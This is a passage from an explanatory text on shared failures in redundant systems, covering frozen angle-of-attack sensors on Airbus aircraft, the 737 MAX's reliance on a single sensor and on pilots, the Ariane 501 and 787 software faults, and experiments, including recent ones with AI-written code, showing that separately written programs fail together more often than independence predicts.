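Neither remedy would have helped the 777, because the cold would have reached both fuel systems wherever their pipes ran, even if different mechanics had serviced the engines in different months. Nor would either remedy stop airspeed sensors from freezing together. Designers can make every channel able to withstand the condition, as Rolls-Royce tried to do, but only if they know about it. They can also build the channels differently from each other, so that a condition that stops one is less likely to stop the other. This can help even against conditions nobody has thought of, but fitting two kinds of engine or fuel system to one aircraft would be expensive, and both might still be vulnerable to the same ice.

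## Sensors that failed alike and pilots counted as a separate layer

A failed sensor can be hard to recognise because its wrong reading may look reasonable. Aircraft carry several sensors for each important measurement so that computers can compare the readings and ignore one that disagrees. This works as long as most of the sensors are right, but on two Airbus flights, two of the three sensors froze at nearly the same angle. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved a different kind of dependence, in which an automatic function relied on a single sensor and Boeing counted on the pilots to correct the function if it went wrong.

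### How computers compare three sensors

The sensors on these flights measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Each sensor has a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow.

Airbus A320-family aircraft have three of these vanes. They also have three pitot tubes, which measure the air pressure that computers use to calculate airspeed, but only two air-temperature probes, according to *A Review of Fault Diagnosis Techniques Applied to Aircraft Air Data Sensors* (Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, 2024). With two probes, computers can detect that the readings disagree but not which one is wrong. A third probe would let them use the two readings that agree.

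The flight control computers on one Airbus A321 averaged the three angle readings and rejected any sensor too far from the average, according to the German accident investigator, BFU (2015). They used only sensors 1 and 2 to control the aircraft, with sensor 3 as a check, unless they had rejected sensor 1 or 2.

Suppose the true angle is 1° and the computers reject any sensor more than 3° from the average. (The 3° is invented for the example.)

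| Situation | Readings | Average | Distances from average | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor stuck at 7° | 7, 1, 1 | 3 | 4, 2, 2 | The stuck sensor |
| Two stuck at 7° | 7, 7, 1 | 5 | 2, 2, 4 | The correct sensor |
| Two stuck at 4° | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | None |
| Two stuck at different angles | 7, −5, 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 0 | Both stuck sensors |

When two wrong sensors agree, the correct one is twice as far from the average as either of them, so it is the first to cross the limit. Using the middle reading instead of the average wouldn't help, because the middle of 7, 7 and 1 is 7. In the last row, two sensors have also failed, but the computers make the right choice. For a voting system, it matters a great deal whether a shared cause makes the channels fail in the same way.

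Write S1, S2 and S3 for the separate failures of the three sensors. Any two can defeat the vote, so the fault tree reads

S1S2 + S1S3 + S2S3

If each sensor sticks on one flight in 100,000, the product rule gives 3 × 10^-10 per flight, but ice makes a second sensor much more likely to stick on a flight where the first one has. Even that figure would seem pessimistic if the sensors stuck at random angles, because two of them would usually disagree. Ice makes them likely to agree, because both vanes read correctly until they freeze. If they freeze at about the same time, they show about the same angle.

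Lopes and colleagues, two of whom work at Airbus, write that voting has proved reliable many times but that simultaneous, consistent faults can make it give a wrong result. Besides icing, they list lightning, damage to the aircraft's nose that disturbs the airflow around several sensors, and pitot tube covers that mechanics forget to remove.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The German airline XL Airways was about to return the aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems. *Information Sheet I*, a summary by the French accident investigator BEA, reports that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at 32,000 feet and stayed that way for the rest of the flight.

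According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's final report, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days before the flight. The maintenance manual required them to tape over the gaps around the sensors, but they probably did not do so properly. Water got into at least two of the three sensors. The aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensors, so the water froze on the bearings and held the vanes at 4.2° and 3.7°, normal angles for cruising.

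Nothing seemed wrong, because the aircraft was cruising. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the frozen sensors were a latent failure, and the crew needed them only when they slowed down to check the aircraft's stall protection. This protection is supposed to stop the pilots from raising the nose too far if the angle of attack reaches a certain limit. The captain pulled his sidestick all the way back and waited for the protection to act. The true angle kept increasing, but the two frozen sensors still showed cruising angles, so the protection could not activate.

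Sensor 3 still worked and set off a stall warning when the speed fell to 99 knots. By then, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal tail to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full power, which pushed the nose up further. The computers then reverted to a mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not trim the aircraft by hand. The recording ended 62 seconds after the warning began.

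As with the missing oil seals on the Eastern L-1011, one piece of maintenance affected channels that the fault tree treated as separate.

The crew also relied on the protection they were testing. Airbus's manual called for this check at 10,000 feet or higher and told crews to plan for the protection not working. The pilots began the check at about 4,000 feet without reviewing the altitude and speed limits. The BEA recommended that EASA study better warnings for when flight controls change mode, or better training in recognising the change. It also recommended that EASA work with manufacturers to improve stall training.

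### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when its stall protection activated, although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

The BFU reports that sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° about eight minutes after take-off and sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° a minute later. As on the XL Airways flight, the readings were reasonable when the sensors froze. But the angle at which the protection activates decreases as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound. Near 31,000 feet, that angle had fallen to 4.2°, below the 4.5° that the computers calculated from the frozen sensors. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down.

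The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. As an aircraft speeds up in such a dive, the activation angle decreases further and the computers keep commanding the nose down. In the worst case, even pulling the sidestick fully back cannot stop the descent, according to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018).

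The computers rejected sensor 3, the only correct one, about a minute after the dive began, so the rejection did not cause the dive. When it started, the computers were already using only sensors 1 and 2, and sensor 3 did not yet differ enough from the average for them to reject it.

The rejection did make the fault harder to diagnose. The aircraft displayed a failure message about sensor 3, and the airline's technicians suggested by text message that the crew switch off that sensor's data unit if necessary. The crew tried it, saw no change and switched the unit back on. Meanwhile, they had to hold the sidestick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level.

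The technicians then looked at the sensor readings and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. At 8:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2. With sensor 3 already rejected, the computers changed to a mode without the stall protection. The aircraft then flew normally, and the crew landed safely.

The sensors' manufacturer later examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. Airbus attributed it to freezing. The BFU received airlines' data on how often individual sensors had stuck, and planned to estimate the probability of a similar incident. The data came from sources that had used different methods, and the BFU did not fully know what those methods were. Even good data on individual sensors would not show how often two stick at the same time.

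### What the authorities required

Regulators have known since at least 1991 that angle-of-attack sensors can fail together. Bureau Veritas' *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991) ordered A320 operators to disconnect two wires to prevent two sensors from moving to high angles at the same time, which could make the aircraft pitch down. The shared cause was the command that tested sensors 2 and 3. In 2012, all the angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A330 jammed during a climb and activated the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection. EASA (2012) suspected that the cone-shaped plates on which the sensors were mounted had caused the jam.

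After the Lufthansa incident, EASA acted in three stages.

In December 2014, an emergency procedure became mandatory before each aircraft's next flight. If the stall protection activated wrongly, the crew had to disable it by switching off two of the three data units. Pilots therefore had a way to counter a wrong activation within days, but using it left the aircraft with less protection against a real stall.

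EASA next ordered airlines to fit a newer Thales sensor in positions 1 and 2, the captain's and first officer's, if the existing sensors were of certain makes that seemed more susceptible to bad weather. It still allowed the type fitted to the Lufthansa aircraft in the third position. An aircraft could therefore have two makes of sensor, but if some condition jammed both Thales sensors, they could still outvote the third. Three different makes would protect better against a weakness in any one of them.

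The third measure was new software. A 2016 US rule required a version that better detected blocked sensors, including several blocked at once, according to the US Department of Transportation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade on about 1,250 US aircraft, at up to $8,225 each. A pilots' union wanted the A320 deadline shortened from 36 months to 24, but the FAA kept EASA's schedule.

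The search for shared failures has found at least one problem that had never occurred in service. Airbus simulations showed that an A320neo could become unstable just after take-off if two or three pitot tubes gave similar wrong speeds. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0028* (2022) required new software within nine months. In the meantime, crews had to make extra speed checks during take-off.

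The general problem of detecting sensors that fail together and agree remains open. EASA's *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* describes a €760,000 research project on it, run by Airbus with the Delft University of Technology. Goupil (2026), in *Enhanced Fault Detection and Diagnosis Solutions for Air Data Systems*, notes that certified monitoring still relies mainly on consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection.

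One alternative is a "virtual sensor", which estimates a quantity from other measurements. In steady flight, for example, the wing's lift equals the aircraft's weight, so a computer can estimate the angle of attack from the weight and airspeed without a vane. Ice in the vanes would not affect this estimate, but ice in the pitot tubes would. Lopes and colleagues add that such models often perform poorly in turbulence and strong wind changes. False alarms can also distract the pilots or trigger unnecessary corrections. Goupil therefore proposes testing new monitors on healthy aircraft in stalls, gusts and long, uneventful cruises, where the monitors must report no faults.

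### When the computers hand over to the pilots

Detecting a disagreement between sensors does not always prevent an accident. On 1 June 2009, the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, iced up over the Atlantic. This time the computers detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent. They switched to a mode without protection against excessive angles of attack, as *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* explains, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The pilots stalled the aircraft without recognising it, and all 228 people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

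Switching off a protection that might be using false data is reasonable, but it leaves the pilots as the next layer of defence, and the ice that caused the protection to switch off had also given them unreliable speed readings.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the main surface of the tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

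The aircraft had a second sensor, but a wrong reading from one was enough to activate MCAS. The sensors therefore provided no redundancy, and MCAS could activate wrongly without a shared cause making both fail.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why Boeing considered this acceptable. Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would trim immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for the flight controls of all its models.

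Boeing tested pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column become heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, because it wanted to test the response to the movement whatever its cause, so the pilots did not get the other warnings that a faulty sensor would produce. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots assess it again, and the classification stayed the same.

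On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20° higher than its right. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted. The captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully corrected all but the last few pushes. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

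A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They noticed the automatic trimming and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The captain reconnected the motor, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After the accident, the FAA ordered a more detailed version of the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which stressed leaving the switches in the cutout position. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and its left sensor jumped to a reading 59° above the right one. The crew got similar warnings. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the nose was already trimmed too far down and they had to keep pulling back. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed electric trim again, so the switches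 were probably no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

The stick shaker warned of a stall, which pilots normally correct by lowering the nose, but the real danger was that the nose was already going down. The NTSB notes that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, and that the combination of warnings did not prompt the accident pilots to start the right procedure when MCAS first activated.

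### Why the pilots' response is not an independent factor

Treating the pilots as a second channel, the probability of a catastrophe is

P(sensor fault) × P(crew fails to respond in time, given the sensor fault)

The probability that the crew fails to respond has the same limit as the probability that a second hardware channel fails. If the sensor fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, crews can fail to respond to at most one fault in 10,000.

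By assuming that the pilots would respond, Boeing could use the "major" class, whose limit is 10^-5 per hour instead of 10^-9. Because this limit is 10,000 times higher, the assumption had about the same effect as multiplying by a human failure probability of one in 10,000, but Boeing did not have to provide an estimate that someone could check.

If crews failed only once in 10,000 such sensor faults, it would take about 20,000 faults to expect two crashes. At one fault per 100,000 flight hours, that many would take two billion hours. The second crash came less than five months after the first, so there can't have been anything like 20,000 faults. Crews may have handled other faults without trouble, so we can't conclude from these three flights that two crews in three would fail.

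The simulator tests could not have revealed the problem, because they measured the response to a different situation. Suppose crews fail once in 10,000 times when the stabiliser moves and nothing else happens, but once in ten when the warnings come too. If only 1% of unwanted activations came with the warnings, the average probability of failure would be

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0011

or 11 times the limit. If every activation came from a faulty sensor, as in these accidents, the probability would be 0.1, and the catastrophe rate would be 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times the limit. Further tests without the warnings would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.0001.

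People disagree about how much responsibility the crews bear. The BEA, which took part in the Ethiopian investigation, objected that drafts of the final report paid too little attention to what the crew did, according to Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In*. The question matters for training, but it doesn't justify multiplying the sensor and crew failure probabilities as if they were independent. If better-trained crews would have coped, then the probability that a crew fails to cope depends on training as well as on the warnings, and a safety assessment has to use the value for the crews who will actually fly the aircraft.

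A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, found no method for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design. A cautious alternative is to set the crew's probability of failure to 1, as the FAA does with latent failures in one of its tests. With a sensor fault rate of 10^-5, MCAS would then exceed the catastrophic limit by a factor of 10,000. It would also violate the ban on catastrophic single failures, whatever the fault rate. This assumption is a good way to find out how much a design depends on its pilots, but applying it everywhere would go too far, because pilots do save aircraft from faults that nobody planned for, as the first Lion Air crew did.

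The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. If a manufacturer assumed that pilots would respond promptly to a fault, the NTSB wanted it to consider every warning the fault could produce and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. This applied to the 737 MAX and all other US-certified transport aircraft. The NTSB also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and make those methods part of certification.

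The NTSB's last two recommendations were to develop design standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and to require that such systems be installed. The NTSB pointed to Air France 447, where the BEA had found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew diagnose the blocked pitot tubes. A clearer display would probably have helped there and on the 737 MAX, but it would need information that the fault had not corrupted. On the Lufthansa flight, the failure message was clear enough, but it named the only working sensor.

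## Design errors shared by redundant computers

Redundant computers that run copies of one program share every mistake in it from the day they enter service, whereas sensors can freeze together only after ice reaches several of them. A second computer protects against random hardware faults, such as a cracked solder joint, but a programming mistake that stops the first computer will usually stop the second as well.

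One remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs. Experiments since the 1980s show that this usually makes a system more reliable, but by much less than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities would suggest.

### Why copies fail together

A program does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that if a program fails once on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone corrects the mistake. Its failures still look random because nobody can predict when such an input will arrive. The program's failure probability is the probability of receiving an input it gets wrong.

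Two copies get exactly the same inputs wrong. If both receive the same input, P(B given A) is 1, and the second copy adds no protection. Suppose each of two computers has a hardware failure rate of 10^-5 per hour, and a mistake in their common program shows up at a rate of 10^-7 per hour. For one-hour flights, the probability of losing both is

10^-5 × 10^-5 + 10^-7 ≈ 10^-7

A third computer would reduce the hardware term to 10^-15 and leave the total where it was.

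The 10^-7 figure is plausible. Littlewood and colleagues cite an analysis of FAA records that tentatively put the failure rate of some avionics software between 10^-8 and 10^-6 per hour, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Failures in those systems had already led the FAA to issue directives, and the rate for other systems appeared to be much lower.

Redundant computers with the same design don't always fail at the same moment. Some software failures depend on what else the computer is doing or what is in its memory, so two units that started at different times can behave differently. But redundant units usually measure the same motion of the same vehicle, and the units on the first flight of Ariane 5 had very little chance to behave differently.

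### Ariane 501

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996).

Two inertial reference systems measured the rocket's motion. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup to the other. The backup's computer stopped 36.7 seconds into the sequence, and the active unit failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. These times come from the official summary, parts of which Kristiansen (1996) posted to an online forum on computer risks.

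The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) traced both failures to the same instruction. The program tried to convert a 64-bit number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. The programmers had protected some similar conversions against overflow but not this one, and the specification required the unit to shut down its processor after such an error.

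By then the calculation served no purpose, because it belonged to a function that aligns the unit before lift-off. Engineers had kept the function running during flight because of a requirement of Ariane 4, the earlier rocket from which they took the program. Ariane 4 gained horizontal velocity more slowly, so the number had always fitted. Its successful flights were therefore poor evidence that the program would work on Ariane 5.

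Write U1 and U2 for hardware failures of the two units, and X for a flight on which the number gets too large. A fault tree that considered only hardware would have contained U1U2, but the correct expression is

X + U1U2

On Ariane 5's normal trajectory, the probability of X was close to 1.

Shutting down a processor makes sense if its hardware has failed at random, because the backup almost certainly still works. The board found that the programme's engineers had considered only random failures. Here the shutdown did more harm than the error, since the rocket didn't need the calculation's result. In ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the board asks that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data, and that the alignment function be switched off immediately after lift-off. ESA acknowledges that ground tests missed the problem partly because the simulations left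 that function out.

### The 787's generator control units

Boeing found a software error in the 787 during laboratory testing, before it had caused an accident. The error was in all four main generator control units, which control the generators on the engines. A counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into failsafe mode, according to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015). If all four units were switched on at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode together, in any phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, and the pilots could lose control.

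The directive doesn't describe the counter, but a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after almost exactly 248 days (2^31 counts).

On an aircraft that was never switched off, each unit would overflow about once every 5,965 hours. If the four units overflowed at unrelated times, the product rule would give a probability of about 8 × 10^-16 that all four did so on the same one-hour flight. If their counters started together, the probability would be 1 in 5,965.

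If mechanics had switched on the four units on different days, this mistake would have shut down one generator at a time instead of cutting all power at once. The FAA chose a simpler precaution and required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which reset the counters long before they could overflow. It estimated that each reset would cost $85 per aircraft, for 28 American aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this task with new software.

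On both Ariane and the 787, each unit responded to the error by protecting itself. A failsafe mode is safe for the aircraft only if another unit keeps working, and engineers can't assume that when the units run copies of the same program.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, all the programs run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters expected that separate teams would rarely make the same mistake. Some argued that each program would then need less testing, and one suggestion was to get programs by mail order from hobbyists.

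In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

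The researchers gave the students 15 worked examples and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the mistakes that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program. They estimated that a million inputs represented about twenty years of operation.

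Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To see how many coincidences to expect by chance, let p1 to p27 be the programs' separate failure rates. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is

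P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27)

The probability of two or more failures on the same input is 1 minus the probability of no failures (P0) and the probability of exactly one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, the expected count over a million inputs would be 127. The standard deviation is about 11, so the observed count is about 100 standard deviations too high. Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

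Some pairs failed together much more often than you would expect from the total. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from California, failed on every one of those, though it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs overall.

Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a voting group of three failed on 0.004%. Given the programs' individual failure rates, voting would have reduced the rate by a factor of more than 600 if they had failed independently.

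The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the task required. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This error made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

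Counting identical mistakes is a poor way to measure whether programs fail independently. Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The researchers later found that many coincident failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

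### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested N-version programming properly. They called the programming process casual, the acceptance tests inadequate and the task too small. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long, while one used in an experiment by Avizienis's group was 64 pages. The critics said that the six programs in that experiment had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

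In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and that the students had done their own testing first. The students' programs failed much less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments for which failure rates had been published. The 64-page specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and variables, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

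Knight and Leveson's most important reply was that the other group had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs' failures were independent. That group's own results give some reason to doubt that they were. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leaves those that many people make, because test designers overlook the same things.

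A larger project led by NASA also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The project's published report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, states that redundancy can bring large gains for hardware that wears out, while the gain for software depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

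The size of the effect differed a lot between experiments. In the NASA project, single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, and groups of three failed on 0.02%. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about 0.01%, so the product rule was wrong by a factor of about two. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, it was wrong by a factor of 30 to 40.

The critics' objection to the use of students and small programs was reasonable, and Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other applications. But a maker who multiplies the failure probabilities of two programs needs evidence that the programs fail independently, and the critics had none. Better methods might well reduce the number of shared mistakes, but someone would have to measure by how much, and a factor of two in one project does not justify assuming the same in the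 next.

### Inputs of varying difficulty

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could all have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose programs would get it wrong. Choose two programs at random from this population. On a given input, the probability that both fail is θ(x)², and over all inputs it is

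P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

This is the same formula as for channels that share harsh conditions, with difficult inputs replacing harsh flights. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

The variance can matter a lot in software, because most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Eckhardt and Lee had no measured values of θ, so they made up a plausible set. In it, all programmers handle the same 98.98% of inputs correctly, and between 1% and 10% of programmers get each remaining input wrong. The average failure probability is then about 2 × 10^-4. The product rule gives a probability of 4 × 10^-8 that two programs both fail, but the formula gives 6 × 10^-6, about 145 times as much. Getting the failure probability of a majority vote below 10^-9 would take 17 programs,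 instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

Reliable programs are no more likely to fail independently than unreliable ones. Let θ be the probability that a separately developed program fails on a given input. If θ is 0.1 for a handful of inputs and zero for the rest, each program will fail very rarely, but when one does, the probability that another fails on the same input is 0.1.

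Voting can even raise the probability of failure on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If θ is 0.6 for some input, a single program fails on it with a probability of 0.6, and a majority of three fails with a probability of 0.65. This probability approaches 1 as more programs vote. Adding programs therefore does not always make a system more reliable, although Eckhardt and Lee considered such cases unlikely.

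The model describes an average over all the pairs of programs that the population could produce. A particular pair can do better than that average. If its two programs fail on entirely different inputs, they will never fail together. A manufacturer could look for such a pair by testing, but for very rare failures the tests would take far too long.

### Programs that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from the same population, so an input that was hard for one author was equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty for each input, θA(x) and θB(x), and

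P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. The same happens when one channel is sensitive to heat and another to cold.

Suppose 1% of inputs involve nearly parallel lines, and a different 1% involve very large numbers. Programs written with method A fail only on 2% of the first group, and programs written with method B fail only on 2% of the second. Each program has an average failure probability of 2 × 10^-4. Two programs written with method A fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.02² = 4 × 10^-6. If their failures were independent, the probability would be 4 × 10^-8. A program written with method A and one written with method B never fail together, because they fail on different inputs.

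The possibility of negative covariance is a good argument for making the programs differ on purpose, because teams left alone may choose the same methods. But it doesn't identify which methods have a negative covariance. Nobody knows the difficulty of each input in advance, and some problems, such as an ambiguous specification, are likely to be hard for every method. A manufacturer can't claim a joint failure probability below the product of the individual probabilities merely because two teams used different languages.

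### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made it easy to produce many programs for one task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents that write and test code on their own. They used the original specification with five agent systems and 23 models to produce programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 tests.

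Of the 48 programs, 27 did not fail on any of the million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if failures had been independent. The main cause was a geometrical shortcut used for two of the 15 conditions. These conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Different agents made this mistake, in all three languages.

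Writing the programs in different languages made little difference. Both programs failed at least once in 146 of the mixed-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also formed every group of three programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which they take as strong evidence that the technique is useful. However, one very poor program accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total for all 48 programs. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173, which makes the improvement look much smaller.

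About 68% of the groups never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but not those that several shared.

The specification's ambiguity about how to compare angles with limited precision also caused failures in two other conditions. Knight and Leveson had judged that none of the common mistakes they described came from the specification, though their students' cosine error also involved comparing angles with limited precision. The same few passages seem to have been difficult for students in the 1980s and for AI models forty years later. However, the AI experiment used only one small specification and one program per combination of agent, model and language.

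Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a broader experiment, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured the improvement from voting among the remaining programs as a share of the improvement expected if those programs failed independently.

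| Groups of three programs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 |

Using different models had the largest effect, and changing the prompt had almost none. Groups of five did no better than groups of three on this measure. On average, 66% of pairs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. This rose to 72% for tests at the limits of the allowed inputs, which are a likely place for a fault to survive into service.

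Mixing models didn't produce the most reliable groups, though. Groups of three programs from a single model solved 92% of problems completely, compared with 90% for mixed groups, probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests. Adding a weak program can make a group less reliable even if it makes the group more diverse. Most of the twelve models were small or fairly old by late-2026 standards, so newer models might share fewer mistakes or make fewer overall.

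### Diversity on Airbus and Boeing aircraft

Airbus has used separately written programs since the A310, in which two programs on different microprocessors control the flaps and slats. Knight and Leveson describe how the system compares the two outputs and disconnects if they differ by too much for too long. Two programs are enough here because the crew can land safely without the system. The comparison catches any error that affects the programs differently, but not one that makes both produce the same wrong command.

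The A320 cannot simply disconnect its flight controls. It has two elevator-and-aileron computers and three spoiler-and-elevator computers, and either type can control the aircraft's pitch. The two types have different manufacturers, processors and specifications. Each computer also has a command channel and a monitor channel with separate programs, so the two types run four programs in all. If the channels in one computer disagree, that computer stops controlling the surfaces and another takes over.

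Boeing instead put the diversity inside each computer on the 777. The aircraft has three identical primary flight computers, each with three lanes. The lanes use different compilers and processors from different manufacturers, but they share the same source code.

| Source of the mistake | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 primary flight computers |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Covered between the two types of computer | Covered between lanes |
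| Compiler | Covered between the two types of computer | Covered between lanes |
| Source code | Covered, unless several teams make the same mistake | Not covered |
| Specification of one type of computer | Partly covered, because the other type has a different specification | Not covered |
| Requirements for the whole aircraft | Not covered | Not covered |

An Ariane-style conversion error in the 777's source code would be present in all nine lanes. On the A320, several teams would have to make the same error in separate programs. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that this is more likely than the product rule predicts, but it is still much less likely than when the computers share source code.

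Pilots can also fly both aircraft without these computers. On the 777, their commands can bypass the primary flight computers and go to the electronics that drive the control surfaces. The A320 has mechanical connections to the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser. These backups can protect against mistakes in both source code and specifications because they do a simpler job in a different way. They help only if the aircraft or its crew detects the problem in time, which may be impossible when an erroneous command occurs close to the ground.

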